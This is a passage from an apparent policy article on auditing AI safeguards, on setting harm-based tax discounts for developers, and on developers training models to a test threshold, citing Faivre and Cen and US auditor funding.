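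An audit would therefore have to measure harm among real users, on the version of the model they use. A developer could help by introducing a safeguard for a random half of its accounts and comparing the number of frauds that investigators confirm in each half. If 1 account in 10,000 normally leads to a confirmed fraud and the safeguard prevents 40% of them, a developer with a million accounts in each group would expect about 100 cases without the safeguard and 60 with it, a clear difference. A small developer with 50,000 in each would expect five and three, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the large firm could earn its discount, even if the safeguard worked equally well for both. The comparison also would not reveal r, because the swindlers who left would be on another developer's system.

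Auditors could more easily check whether a firm verifies its customers' identity, keeps its logs or reports incidents. But officials would still need evidence of how much harm each practice prevents to set the discount. They have that evidence for a filter on a gas turbine, because engineers can measure the exhaust before and after.

If the discount were an exemption for any model that scores 90%, a developer would have a strong reason to get from 89% to 90%, perhaps by training for the test, and no reason to go further. A discount that grew with each point would remove that threshold, but developers would still have a reason to train for the test. Faivre and Cen want officials to update the tests and watch for gaming, and they doubt that every harm should have a price. A lower rate for a hiring system that discriminates less often would still imply that some discrimination is acceptable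 for a fee.

Governments would also have to pay for the auditors. Faivre and Cen report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, received at most $10 million for 2026. Virginia can keep sixty times as much each year from its electricity tax, but the money goes into the state's general fund.
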